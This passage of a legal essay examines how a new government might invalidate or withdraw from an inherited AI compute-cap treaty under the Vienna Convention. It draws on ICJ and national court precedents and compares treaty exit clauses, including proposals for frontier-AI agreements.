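Article 47 covers the related case in which a government limits a particular negotiator's authority. For example, a cabinet might tell its envoy to sign a compute accord only if the cap is above a certain figure, and the envoy might accept a lower one. The state cannot rely on that instruction unless it notified the other negotiating states before the envoy consented.

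Under Article 45, a state can lose even a well-founded plea that a treaty is invalid if, after becoming aware of the facts, it expressly agrees that the treaty is valid or behaves as though it were. The article sets no fixed deadline. Because the party is the state, what it knew and did under the previous government should still count after a change of government. A new government that keeps performing the treaty while its lawyers consider the matter may also lose the plea.

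A state that can still raise the plea must follow the procedure in Article 65 before declaring the treaty void. It must notify the other parties of its claim, the step it proposes and its reasons, and normally wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement.

Under Article 44, the state must normally challenge the whole treaty, so a government could not declare its own compute cap invalid and continue to inspect the other country's data centres. If the challenge succeeds, Article 69 makes the treaty void, and each party can ask the other to restore the earlier position as far as possible. Inspectors could return the records they had copied, but a company could not recover two years in which it had not trained a larger model. Acts the parties performed in good faith before the challenge do not become unlawful merely because the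 treaty was invalid.

### How the plea failed before the International Court of Justice

On 1 June 1975, the heads of state of Nigeria and Cameroon, Yakubu Gowon and Ahmadou Ahidjo, signed a declaration in Maroua, Cameroon, that extended their maritime boundary. Army officers overthrew Gowon eight weeks later. By its own account, Nigeria maintained from 1977 that the declaration did not bind it because the Supreme Military Council, which then held executive power, had never approved it.

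The International Court of Justice (2002) rejected this argument in *Cameroon v. Nigeria*. The declaration recorded what the two leaders had agreed and did not call for ratification, so it had entered into force on signature. The court accepted that the rule Nigeria relied on was fundamentally important, but held that a limit on a head of state's power to make treaties is not manifest "unless at least properly publicized". It held that this was particularly so because international law treats heads of state as representing their countries without written authority.

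Nigeria argued that neighbours normally follow each other's constitutional affairs, and that few limits matter more than those on making treaties. The court replied that states have no general legal duty to follow constitutional developments in other states. Nigeria also produced a letter of August 1974 in which Gowon told Ahidjo that a joint commission's views "must be subject to the agreement of the two Governments". But in the next paragraph Gowon wrote that the two of them could reach an acceptable decision together. The court did not regard the letter as a specific warning, and noted that it concerned a different meeting.

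Nigeria's later conduct also counted against it. In July 1975 the two countries corrected an error in the declaration, which would have been pointless if the declaration had no legal force. The court held Nigeria to the boundary Gowon had agreed to.

This judgment leaves open whether a well-publicised limit would always be manifest, because the words "at least" make publicity a minimum. The powers of a military council are also much less familiar abroad than the US Senate's power over treaties. A successor who wanted to escape an American treaty would stress both points.

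In the second case, parliament had voted against the agreement. The dispute in the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation in the Indian Ocean (Somalia v. Kenya)* (2017) arose partly from a memorandum that the two governments signed in Nairobi on 7 April 2009. Each agreed not to object when the other submitted its outer continental shelf claim to a UN commission. The memorandum was to enter into force on signature. Somalia's minister for national planning signed with written full powers that the prime minister had issued the day before.

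Somalia's transitional parliament debated the memorandum and rejected it on 1 August 2009. The country's interim charter allowed the president to sign binding agreements on condition that parliament ratified them. Somalia later claimed that its minister had told the Kenyans at the signing that parliament would have to ratify the memorandum.

The court found no evidence for that claim and noted that such a warning would have contradicted the memorandum's clause on entry into force. Neither that clause nor the minister's full powers mentioned ratification, so there was no reason to suppose that Kenya knew of any defect. Parliament's vote could not change this, because a breach has to be evident when the state gives its consent, and the vote came almost four months later.

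Somalia had also lost the right to make this argument through its conduct. On 19 August 2009, less than three weeks after the vote, its prime minister wrote to the UN Secretary-General and repeated Somalia's consent. A letter reporting the rejection reached the UN only in March 2010, and Somalia never notified Kenya directly. The court concluded that the memorandum was a valid treaty. Neither country had joined the Vienna Convention, so the court applied Articles 45 and 46 as customary law. It would presumably do the same for the United States, which has not joined either.

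In practice, Somalia was able to obstruct the agreement for a time. It objected to Kenya's submission in February 2014, and the commission set the submission aside. Somalia withdrew the objection in July 2015, and the commission began examining the submission later that year. Somalia was already complying with the memorandum again when the court declared it binding.

Kenya gained little from the ruling. It had wanted the memorandum to be valid because it read one paragraph as a promise to settle the maritime boundary by negotiation, which would have kept the case out of court. The judges found no such promise and let Somalia's case proceed. An adviser defending an inherited AI accord should therefore check what it requires before spending much effort on whether it is valid.

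### When a court at home rejects the agreement

A national court or the European Union's court may rule that the government acted unlawfully in making an agreement, but the ruling doesn't release the state from its obligations to the other states.

The Court of Justice in Luxembourg drew this distinction in a case about an antitrust agreement. In September 1991 the European Commission and the US government agreed to notify each other of competition cases, share information and coordinate enforcement. The agreement took effect on signature, and either side could end it with 60 days' notice. France sued, with support from Spain and the Netherlands. It argued that the Commission could negotiate such agreements but only the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, could conclude them.

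In *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), the Commission called the agreement an administrative arrangement and argued that a failure to perform it could lead only to its termination, not to an international claim. The Court of Justice of the European Communities rejected that argument. It had "no doubt" that the agreement bound the Communities, which could be liable if the Commission failed to perform it. But the Court also ruled that the Commission had lacked the power to conclude the agreement, and declared the Commission's act void.

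The court thus annulled a decision taken in Brussels but left the obligation to the United States in place. It did not discuss Article 46 and had no jurisdiction over the United States.

The European side repaired the defect rather than using it to leave the agreement. In October 1994, two months after the judgment, the European Commission's *Commission communication to the Council concerning cooperation with the United States* (1994) proposed that the Council conclude the agreement. The Council of the European Union's *Decision of the Council and the Commission of 10 April 1995* (1995) approved it and applied it from 23 September 1991, the day it was first signed, so there was no gap. This was easy because the Council was willing to approve the contents, whereas a government that had campaigned against an AI accord would not want to repair such a defect.

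The person relying on the treaty fared worse in Sri Lanka's case. In 1997 Sri Lanka joined the Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. Nallaratnam Singarasa, who was serving a long prison sentence, filed a complaint. Scoop's *Supreme Court removes country from obligations under international law* reports that in 2004 the committee told Sri Lanka to provide a remedy, including compensation and either release or a retrial. Singarasa then went to Sri Lanka's Supreme Court.

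The court refused to help in September 2006. It held that the covenant bound Sri Lanka internationally but gave people no new rights at home until parliament legislated, according to the Centre for Policy Alternatives' *GSP Plus and the ICCPR* (2015). It also held that joining the Optional Protocol had been unconstitutional, because the protocol let a foreign committee exercise judicial power within Sri Lanka. The Sunday Times, a Sri Lankan newspaper, carried criticism that nobody had raised or argued this point in the case.

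The ruling did not remove Sri Lanka from the protocol. The Sunday Times expected in *Will SC ruling pose major problems for Lanka?* (2006) that the country would have to consider withdrawing, but Sri Lanka did not withdraw. The Human Rights Committee continued to treat it as bound and to decide complaints against it. In 2011, for example, the Committee upheld a complaint by Pathmini Peiris over her husband's killing.

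Sri Lanka would probably have failed if it had pleaded Article 46. The constitutional rule concerned who may exercise judicial power, and it is at least doubtful that this is a rule about who may conclude treaties. Sri Lanka had also spent years answering complaints under the protocol, including Singarasa's, which looks like acquiescence. *Sri Lanka's Supreme Court decision undermines human rights protection* argues that the judgment itself violated the country's human rights obligations. This argument is serious because a state is responsible under international law for what its courts do.

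Ghana's Supreme Court challenged the international rule more directly. In January 2016 President John Mahama's government agreed, through diplomatic notes, to take in two Yemenis whom the United States had held at Guantanamo Bay for about 14 years. It promised to resettle them and keep them under surveillance for at least two years. Two Ghanaian citizens sued, relying on Article 75 of the constitution, which makes every "treaty, agreement or convention" subject to ratification by parliament.

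Mahama's party lost power while the case was pending. According to MyJoyOnline, the new government had attacked the deal while in opposition but defended it in court. Its lawyers used Article 46 to argue that the agreement bound Ghana because any breach of Ghana's constitution had not been manifest to the Americans.

In June 2017, six of the seven judges of the Supreme Court of Ghana ruled against the government in *Margaret Banful and Henry Nana Boakye v. The Attorney-General*. Chief Justice Sophia Akuffo held that the notes created obligations for Ghana and therefore needed parliament's approval, whatever the government called them. She called the ICJ's view that states need not keep track of each other's constitutional law "untenable". She reasoned that in an age of written constitutions, embassies and modern technology, a state should check whether its partner has the power to make the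 agreement.

Kwadam, a Ghanaian judge, objects that this reverses the burden of proof in Article 46 by making the foreign partner investigate Ghana's procedures. Kwadam is right about current international law, and a national court cannot change the rule for other countries. But Kwadam goes too far in treating parliamentary ratification as a domestic formality that no foreign state could be expected to notice. Article 75 is short, public and broad, and American diplomats in Accra could easily have read it, so Ghana would have had a better plea than Nigeria.

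Ghana might still have lost. Its own government thought that Article 75 did not cover diplomatic notes, and the dissenting judge, William Atuguba, thought that the executive could admit foreigners without asking parliament. If a Supreme Court judge did not see a breach, it is hard to argue that one was objectively evident to the United States.

No international court had to decide whether the missing approval released Ghana, and the United States got what it had bargained for. The Ghanaian court gave the government three months to submit the agreement to parliament or return the men, according to Digital Journal's *Ghana court rules transfer of ex-Guantanamo detainees unconstitutional*. This undercuts Kwadam's complaint that the judges left no room for later ratification. Parliament ratified the agreement at the start of August (Ghana MPs, 2017), and the foreign minister told members that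 the obligation would expire on 6 January 2018 unless the two countries agreed otherwise.

The ruling may matter more for later agreements. In 2025 Ghana agreed with the United States to receive deportees. JURIST's *Does Ghana’s Deportation Deal With the US Breach Constitutional Procedure?* (2025) applied the 2017 judgment to that deal and concluded that the president cannot bind the country alone. That is correct under Ghanaian law, but under international law the missing approval releases Ghana only if the breach was manifest. A breach in 2025 is more likely to count as manifest than one in 2016, because Ghana's highest court has since ruled publicly, in a case about an American agreement, that even diplomatic notes need parliament's approval.

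### A compute cap that Congress never saw

Suppose the American and Chinese presidents sign a treaty that limits how much computing power any company in either country may use to train a single AI model. Each country's inspectors may visit the other's laboratories. The treaty uses "shall" throughout and enters into force on signature. The American president never sends it to the Senate or asks Congress for a statute. Eighteen months later, a new American president takes office and declares the treaty void.

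The successor could easily meet the first two conditions of Article 46, because the requirement of Senate consent is a rule about competence to conclude treaties and is plainly of fundamental importance. The dispute would be over whether the breach was manifest.

The successor has a respectable case. The Senate's role has been in a published constitution since the eighteenth century, and its refusal to approve the Treaty of Versailles made that role famous. The role of Nigeria's military council was far less publicized. Chinese diplomats also follow Congress closely and would know that major American arms control agreements, including Nixon's interim missile freeze, have usually gone to Congress. It would be very unusual for a president alone to promise a cap on what private American companies may build, and a careful foreign ministry ought to have asked about it.

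China would answer that the Senate is well known to have a role in approving treaties, but that it is unclear where that role ends. Most binding American agreements are executive agreements, and a foreign government cannot reliably tell which legal basis a president has relied on. American courts seldom settle the question either, as the failed challenge to the North American Free Trade Agreement showed.

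China could add that heads of state can bind their countries without presenting proof of their authority, and that the American president signed a text that took effect immediately. If the State Department's lawyers had approved the signature, China could hardly be expected to know that it violated American constitutional law.

China's argument is stronger, though by a smaller margin than in the ICJ's two cases. The successor has to show that the *violation* was obvious, and the Senate's well-known role proves only that the rule exists. Because the successor has the burden of proof, doubt about whether a compute cap needed a vote counts against it. A tribunal would also know that accepting the plea would cast doubt on thousands of other American executive agreements.

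Some facts could reverse this result. Congress might pass a law before the signing that forbids any compute agreement without its approval. The United States might send China a diplomatic note saying that the president's signature would be subject to a vote. Or internal Chinese documents might show that China's negotiators knew the president lacked the power and hurried to sign anyway, which would be hard to reconcile with good faith. A cap on military computing would also help the successor, because the Arms Control and Disarmament Act expressly restricts what the executive may promise about armaments. A letter from a group of senators would help much less, since senators do not speak for the United States to other countries.

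If a cabinet secretary had signed without authority and the United States had never confirmed the signature, the successor could rely on Article 8 and would not need Article 46.

Delay in raising the plea could defeat it even if the breach was manifest. The American government knew on the day of signature that Congress had not voted, and it then applied the treaty for eighteen months. The successor might object that a president who bypassed Congress should not be able to cure the breach by continuing to apply the treaty. The objection is fair as a matter of constitutional principle, but the ICJ's cases offer little support for it. The correction that counted against Nigeria dates from July 1975, while Gowon was still in power, so the leader who had exceeded his authority also helped to confirm the agreement.

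Protests in Congress would not be enough to preserve the plea. Somalia's parliament rejected the memorandum, but the court still considered what the government told the UN and Kenya. The new president would therefore have to write to Beijing, citing the missing vote, soon after taking office and before hosting another round of Chinese inspectors.

A later Chinese government could try the same plea but would probably do worse, because an outsider can't easily tell which agreements are important enough to need the Standing Committee's approval.

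A court would probably never hear this dispute. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, so the court could rule only if the treaty sent disputes to it or both governments agreed to go to court. Otherwise the two foreign ministries would exchange legal arguments, and other governments would decide which side they believed.

### Bound but unable to perform

If China wins the argument, it has a valid treaty that the American government may have no power to carry out. The president can order federal agencies to keep their own training runs below the cap. But limiting private companies and inspecting their laboratories would need legislation, and after *Medellín* an American court is very unlikely to accept a president's signature as a substitute.

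The problem would therefore begin under the president who signed the cap. The United States would be in breach as soon as an American company exceeded the cap, just as it was in breach when Texas executed Medellín. The lack of a statute would not excuse the breach.

If every company voluntarily stayed below the cap, the United States would be keeping that part of its promise even though no law compelled the companies to comply. This would last only until one company decided that building a larger model was worth the diplomatic trouble.

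Congress could fix this by approving the treaty late and passing implementing legislation, much as the Council in Brussels and Ghana's parliament approved agreements after the event, but nobody could force it to. A later president who opposed the cap could decline to ask for the legislation, and the treaty would still bind the United States while the companies ignored it. At the signing, China would have done better to ask whether Congress had passed a law to enforce the cap, because a valid signature gives China a legal claim against the United States but no control over what American laboratories train.

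## When international law lets a later government leave

Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a new government that cannot have an inherited treaty declared invalid can leave it only as the treaty itself or the Convention allows. The Convention does not list an election among the grounds for leaving, so a government elected after campaigning against an AI treaty can leave it only in the ways open to the government that signed it.

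### The treaty's own clause, or everyone's consent

Many treaties have a withdrawal clause, and Article 54 lets a state leave by meeting the clause's conditions. Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that an exit ignoring those conditions has no effect, so the state remains a party and may be in breach once it stops performing.

Article 54 also lets a state leave at any time if all the parties agree. If a new American president and the Chinese government both wanted to end a bilateral compute cap, they could do so the same day, even if the treaty required a year's notice. In a treaty with forty parties, any one of them could block this by refusing.

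When a state leaves a treaty with many parties, the others normally remain bound to each other, but a treaty between two states ends when either one leaves.

### When the treaty has no exit clause

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot withdraw from a treaty that does not mention withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. In either case, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

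The Convention does not specify which treaties imply a right to withdraw, because the jurists who prepared it disagreed. Helfer recounts that Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed in 1957 that a treaty without an exit clause should generally end only if all the parties agree, with exceptions such as alliances and commercial treaties. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock instead proposed two lists, neither of which appears in the final article. Under his proposal, states could leave treaties on trade, alliances and technical cooperation, but treaties on disarmament, peace and boundaries would continue indefinitely.

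Waldock's lists are still a sensible guide for AI agreements. An accord under which two institutes compare testing methods is technical cooperation, so a new government could probably leave it with a year's notice. A compute cap looks more like disarmament, so it would probably be harder to leave. Arms control treaties also usually have exit clauses, so a tribunal might infer that negotiators who left one out of a compute cap did so on purpose.

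When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Human Rights Committee concluded that states could not withdraw from it. The covenant has no exit clause, but a protocol from the same negotiations does, so the committee inferred that the omission was deliberate. It added that the rights belonged to the people, who kept them when their government changed. The UN Secretary-General also rejected the withdrawal, because every other party would have to agree to it. In 2000 North Korea sent the committee a report, as parties to the covenant must.

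The United States met less resistance in 2005, when it left the protocol that had let the ICJ rule on the cases of the 51 Mexicans. The protocol has no exit clause, and the American letter gave no notice period. Helfer cites one scholar who believes Article 56 has become customary law. If so, and if the United States had a right to leave at all, it should have given twelve months' notice.

### Hungary and the Danube dams

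The leading case on the other grounds for leaving a treaty followed a much bigger political change than an election. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both under communist rule, agreed to build and operate a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 because of worries about the environment and the cost. Both countries then replaced communist rule with elected governments, and Czechoslovakia began building a substitute, called Variant C, on its own territory.

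In March 1992 Hungary's parliament authorised the government to end the treaty. On 19 May the government gave notice that the treaty would end six days later. In October Czechoslovakia dammed the river and diverted between 80 and 90 percent of the water into a canal on its own territory.

In *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)*, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary's notice of termination had not ended the 1977 treaty. The vote was eleven to four, The Slovak Spectator reported. The treaty had no exit clause, and the court found no implied right to withdraw from a long-term joint investment. The Vienna Convention did not apply directly because both states had joined it only after 1977. But the court applied the convention's Articles 60 to 62 anyway, because it regarded them as customary law in many respects. A court would therefore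 probably apply them to the United States too, although it is not a party to the convention.

If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the other party end or suspend the treaty. A breach is material if a state unlawfully repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. Training a model far above an agreed compute cap would qualify, but filing a report a week late would not.

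Hungary argued that Variant C was a material breach of the treaty. The court held that building it was lawful and that the breach began only when Czechoslovakia diverted the water, five months after Hungary's notice. A government therefore cannot leave an AI treaty because it expects the other side to cheat. Only a breach of the treaty itself counts, so a violation of a separate agreement on chip exports would not justify ending a compute cap. The court added that Hungary would have lost this argument even if it had waited, because its own abandonment of the works had led to Variant C.

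Article 60 is stricter for treaties with more than two parties. If one party breaches such a treaty, the others can end it only by unanimous agreement. One party acting alone can at most suspend it, and only if the breach specially affects that party or radically changes every party's position. A breach of a compute cap could well change every party's position that much, because one state that races ahead threatens all the others.

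Article 61 lets a state claim impossibility when something indispensable to performing the treaty has permanently disappeared or been destroyed. Hungary argued that an environmentally sound joint investment had disappeared. The court answered that the two states could still adjust the project by negotiation under the treaty, and that the joint project could not go ahead originally because Hungary had failed to build its share. Similarly, a president who never asks Congress for the necessary law cannot claim that a compute cap is impossible to perform. An earthquake that destroyed the only laboratory named in a joint testing agreement might make that agreement impossible to perform.

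Hungary also pleaded necessity, meaning an emergency grave enough to excuse a breach. The court held that necessity can excuse a state from its treaty obligations while the emergency lasts but cannot end the treaty. A government might plead necessity if it exceeded a compute cap to stop a devastating cyberattack, but it would have to comply with the cap again afterwards.

### Rapid AI progress as a change of circumstances

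A government that disliked how AI had developed would probably try to leave under Article 62, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. The article applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

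Hungary cited the end of communism, the move to market economies, the project's falling profitability and advances in environmental knowledge and law. The court accepted that political conditions had mattered in 1977, but found them too loosely connected to the treaty's purposes of producing energy, controlling floods and improving navigation. It also found that profitability had not fallen far enough to release Hungary. The environmental developments were not completely unforeseen, and the treaty's articles let the parties take them into account. An ordinary election changes less than the end of communism did, so it will not release a state on this ground either.

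In 1973 the ICJ rejected a new government's argument that technological change let it leave an agreement. Iceland had agreed in 1961 that Britain could bring disputes over wider Icelandic fishing limits to the court. The government that took office after Iceland's 1971 election wanted wider limits and declared the agreement at an end, partly because modern fleets could catch so many more fish. The court held that the change in fishing technology had not radically changed Iceland's obligation to let the court decide the dispute.

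Rapid AI progress would not be a valid ground for leaving, mainly because the parties would have foreseen it. Governments would agree to a compute cap because they expected AI to improve quickly. If the treaty let a technical body adjust the cap, it would also resemble the Danube treaty, which had articles for taking new knowledge into account. Better algorithms may make a fixed cap less useful or more burdensome to follow, but the states would still have the same obligation to keep training runs below a certain size.

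An unexpected scientific discovery would give a government a stronger case for leaving. If researchers found a way to train the most dangerous models on a few laptops, a cap on large training runs would be nearly pointless, and the parties might truthfully say they had not foreseen this. But the cap would be no harder to observe than before, and Article 62 requires a change in the obligations themselves, so their loss of usefulness would not be enough.

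Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that Article 62 could also apply if a state outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties. This is a better argument, since leading states might accept a cap only because no outsider can overtake them, and losing a military lead is more serious than losing money on a dam.

A state that tried to leave under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties because the parties had lost their lead over outsiders would probably fail. The article covers only changes the parties did not foresee. Finke uses nearly the same scenario to calculate how much notice a withdrawal clause should require, and negotiators who had considered it could hardly call it unforeseen. They could write in the preamble that their lead was an essential basis of their consent, which Article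 62 also requires, but this would suggest that they had thought about losing it. A state worried about outsiders would do better to insist on a withdrawal clause.

States rarely succeed in pleading a fundamental change of circumstances. In 1991 the European Community suspended a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia as war broke the country apart. The European Court of Justice let the suspension stand in *Racke* (1998), but it checked only whether the Community had made a manifest error. An AI disaster comparable in scale to that war might meet the standard.

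### Notice, and what survives the exit

A government that relies on breach, impossibility or changed circumstances must follow the same procedure as one that claims a treaty is invalid. Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out this procedure, which usually includes a three-month wait for objections. If the states have not resolved an objection after twelve months, Article 66 lets either of them start conciliation through the UN. The conciliators then have a year to report, and their report is not binding. The process can take more than two years, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes. These rules would not make conciliation available between the United States and China, because the United States has not joined the Convention and China made a reservation to Article 66.

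Courts have disagreed about how much of this procedure is customary law. Hungary and Slovakia accepted that Articles 65 to 67 at least generally reflect customary law, and the ICJ found Hungary's termination premature. But in *Racke*, the European Court of Justice held that the specific steps in Article 65 are not customary. A cautious American government would follow them anyway, since sending a letter and waiting three months is a small burden compared with a dispute over whether it had left.

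Article 67 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a written instrument for the exit itself, so a president's announcement at a rally does not by itself take the country out of an AI treaty. If someone other than the head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs the instrument, the other parties can ask for full powers, a document showing that the signer is authorized to act for the state.

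Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal before the withdrawal takes effect. If a government gives twelve months' notice and loses an election in the tenth month, its successor can revoke the notice. North Korea reversed its 1993 withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before the notice period ended, though without a change of government.

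Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it, but the rights and obligations already created through performance remain. A state that exceeded a compute cap in 2029 and lawfully left in 2030 would still owe reparation for the 2029 breach. It is less clear whether inspectors would have to keep secrets they learned before the exit, so the treaty ought to include an express rule on this.

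### How exit clauses differ

Negotiators can make leaving a treaty much easier or harder than it is under the Convention's default rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty, with commentary, whose exit terms are among the strictest. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The table compares the draft's exit clause with those of the AI convention and older treaties, including the ones Finke surveyed.

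| Agreement | Reason required | Notice | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | None | Two years | No exit before the end of 1936; one state's notice ended the treaty for all |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Extraordinary events | Three months | State must also notify the UN Security Council |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Extraordinary events | Six months | None |
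| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Extraordinary events | Three months | State must also notify the UN Security Council |
| Ozone convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | None | One year | No notice in the first four years |
| START nuclear arms treaty (1991) | Extraordinary events | Six months | None |
| Energy Charter Treaty (1994) | None | One year | No notice in the first five years; existing investments keep protection for 20 years |
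| Paris climate agreement (2015) | None | One year | No notice in the first three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Extraordinary events | One year | No exit while the state is in an armed conflict |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | None | Three to four months | None |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues (2025) | Extraordinary events | One year | State must give up or disable its AI chip clusters |

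The AI convention is among the easiest treaties to leave. Under Article 35, a party can denounce it at any time, and the exit takes effect three to four months later. The Dutch government's treaty database records no denunciations so far.

START, the 1991 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed a party to withdraw if it decided for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had "jeopardized" its "supreme interests". An AI treaty with the same clause would be much easier to leave than one without an exit clause, because the events would not have to be unforeseen or transform the treaty's obligations. AI progress that would not be grounds for leaving under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention could therefore justify withdrawal.

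An election would still not qualify as grounds for leaving, because it is not related to the treaty's subject. But a new government could judge the same AI developments more dangerous than its predecessor did, and leave for that reason. Other parties could accuse it of bad faith, but this would be hard to prove if the government had cited real events. Several states have disputed North Korea's second withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 2003.

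The Energy Charter Treaty lets a state leave without giving a reason. Withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, but a survival clause protects existing foreign investments for another 20 years. If a compute accord copied these terms and a foreign company built a data centre in 2030, a new government that gave notice in 2032 would leave in 2033 but owe the company the accord's protections until 2053. Survival clauses reassure investors, but they limit the choices of voters who may not have been born when the government accepted them. *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability* (Huikuri and Shim, 2025) finds that bilateral investment treaties vary significantly in how long they bind a state after it decides to withdraw.

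Scher and colleagues go further and try to make withdrawal safe for everyone else. During the one-year notice period, the departing state would have to move its AI chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to approved control outside its territory, or make them permanently inoperable. After it left, the remaining parties could still act against it, including with military force, if it tried to build superintelligence. They acknowledge in their commentary that these measures go beyond what past withdrawal clauses readily offer.

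The draft leaves open whether a state that gave notice but refused to surrender its chips would no longer be a party after twelve months. It would remain a party if surrender is a condition of leaving, but if surrender is only a duty during the notice period, it would be out, though liable for the breach. The drafters should specify which applies, because a government planning to race ahead on AI would argue that it had left.

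The sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, cited as a precedent for acting against a former party, also offer weaker support than they appear to, because the UN Security Council imposed them under its own powers. A treaty cannot give its parties the Council's power to authorise force.

### Finke's four-month notice period

Finke examined nine treaties on arms and the environment, all in the table above, and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mostly cover a single state leaving before the goal is met. (Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but the treaty requires three.) The Washington Naval Treaty ended for all its parties after one gave notice, but that party did not have to show that the naval race was over. Negotiators who want a compute cap to end once AI is safe enough therefore have few precedents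 to follow.

Finke proposes a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would work out when the parties can safely relax the cap. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Until then, a state could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

The four-month notice period is based on how fast a competitor could build a data centre. Finke imagines a state outside the treaty that used to be far behind but now has enough chips for a training run at the cap and is just starting to build the facility. Finke wants the parties to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. He assumes that the cap equals roughly what a single American data centre contributes to one of today's largest training runs, and uses construction times collected by the research group Epoch AI. The fastest planned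 construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes twelve months, but one frontier data centre was completed in about four. A party that gave notice on the day construction began would therefore be free of the cap at about the time the fastest builder finished.

That calculation depends on the parties noticing the construction site promptly. If they took two months, the outsider could start training two months before they were free to exceed the cap. But training takes time after the building opens, and leading states already have large data centres, so they might catch up quickly.

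The choice of construction time matters more. Four months is the record for one completed facility, while the twelve-month figure for a planned gigawatt-scale centre would support the one-year notice period in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Finke also assumes that construction times will not change and that the parties cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth. If the parties to a treaty tracked chip sales well, they would have earlier warning and could accept a longer notice period.

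Four months' notice of withdrawal is fairly short for an international agreement. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010), which means nearly three quarters of them require more. It is ordinary for arms control, between the three months in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the six in START.

Long notice periods may also discourage sudden, opportunistic exits, an idea that *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) attributes to Koremenos and Nau. With only four months' notice, a party planning to race ahead would leave the others little time to negotiate or prepare. The others could give notice the next day, and the treaty might then collapse in about four months.

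Four months' notice of withdrawal is reasonable if capable outsiders exist and monitoring is poor. With good monitoring, six months or a year would be safer. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That treaty is an odd example, because it let any party end it with two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934.

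### What an unlawful exit costs

A state that leaves without a lawful ground is still a party, and it breaches the treaty whenever it fails to perform. Under the law of state responsibility, it must stop the breach and make reparation, by restoring the earlier position or paying compensation. Its repudiation is also a material breach under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. In a two-party treaty, the other state can then either insist on performance or end the treaty. If it ends the treaty, the new government no longer has to perform it but still owes reparation for the breach.

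The injured state can also take countermeasures, which means breaking one of its own obligations to the wrongdoer in order to make the wrongdoer comply. Under the conditions the ICJ set out in the Danube case, the injured state must first ask the other to stop or make reparation, and its response must be proportionate. The response must also aim to bring the other state back into compliance, so it should be reversible. Slovakia argued that Variant C was a countermeasure, but the court held that taking most of a shared river was out of proportion to Hungary's breach.

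If the United States unlawfully left a compute accord, China could probably suspend a comparable technology agreement for as long as the breach lasted, but it could not use force as a countermeasure.

The court in the Danube case held that the treaty remained in force although both states had broken it. The states claimed damages from each other, and the court suggested that they drop all financial claims as part of a wider settlement. They could not agree on how to carry out the judgment. Slovakia asked the court for a further ruling in 1998 and withdrew that request in 2017.

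Private claims over an unlawful exit can be far more expensive than claims by other governments. If an AI treaty lets foreign companies take a state to arbitration, they keep that right even if the state leaves unlawfully. The Yukos arbitration awards came to $50 billion. Damages between governments would be harder to calculate. If an American laboratory trained a model twice as large as a compute cap allowed, China's financial loss would be unclear, and there might be no court with jurisdiction to decide the claim.

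Finke expects a state that breaks a limit on AI development to suffer mainly through damage to its reputation, which matters more if it still needs to trade with the other states. In a treaty between two leading AI powers, the injured state could also suspend its own compute cap under Article 60 and start training larger models. A government considering whether to abandon the treaty would have to weigh the benefit of escaping the cap against the risk that its rival would escape it too.

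## Who inside the state can decide to leave

International law sets the grounds and notice periods for leaving a treaty, but each state decides which of its institutions can choose to leave. Many constitutions that require a parliamentary vote to join a treaty do not mention leaving one. In those states, presidents and prime ministers have mostly made the decision themselves, so they can end an agreement by letter even if the legislature took years to approve it.

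### Why joining may need a vote when leaving does not

The usual justification for letting a government leave a treaty without parliament's approval is that leaving frees the state from obligations, whereas joining adds new ones. A government may also have to leave quickly, for instance because the other side is cheating, and other states need one clear answer about whether the state has left.

This reasoning is weaker when a treaty has changed domestic law. If people have gained rights they can enforce in court, leaving the treaty may take those rights away. Few citizens would notice if their government left an agreement on an AI hotline, but leaving one that caps training compute could change which models private companies may build.

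In *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal*, Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Mila Versteeg compared the treaty rules of 101 countries between 1815 and 2013 and found a sustained trend towards more parliamentary involvement in making treaties. Many countries still let the executive conclude some binding agreements alone, though usually under significant constraints. More recently, several countries have also stopped their executives from withdrawing from treaties without parliament's approval. Verdier and Versteeg suggest that both changes are a response to treaties' growing influence on domestic law.

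### Goldwater v. Carter

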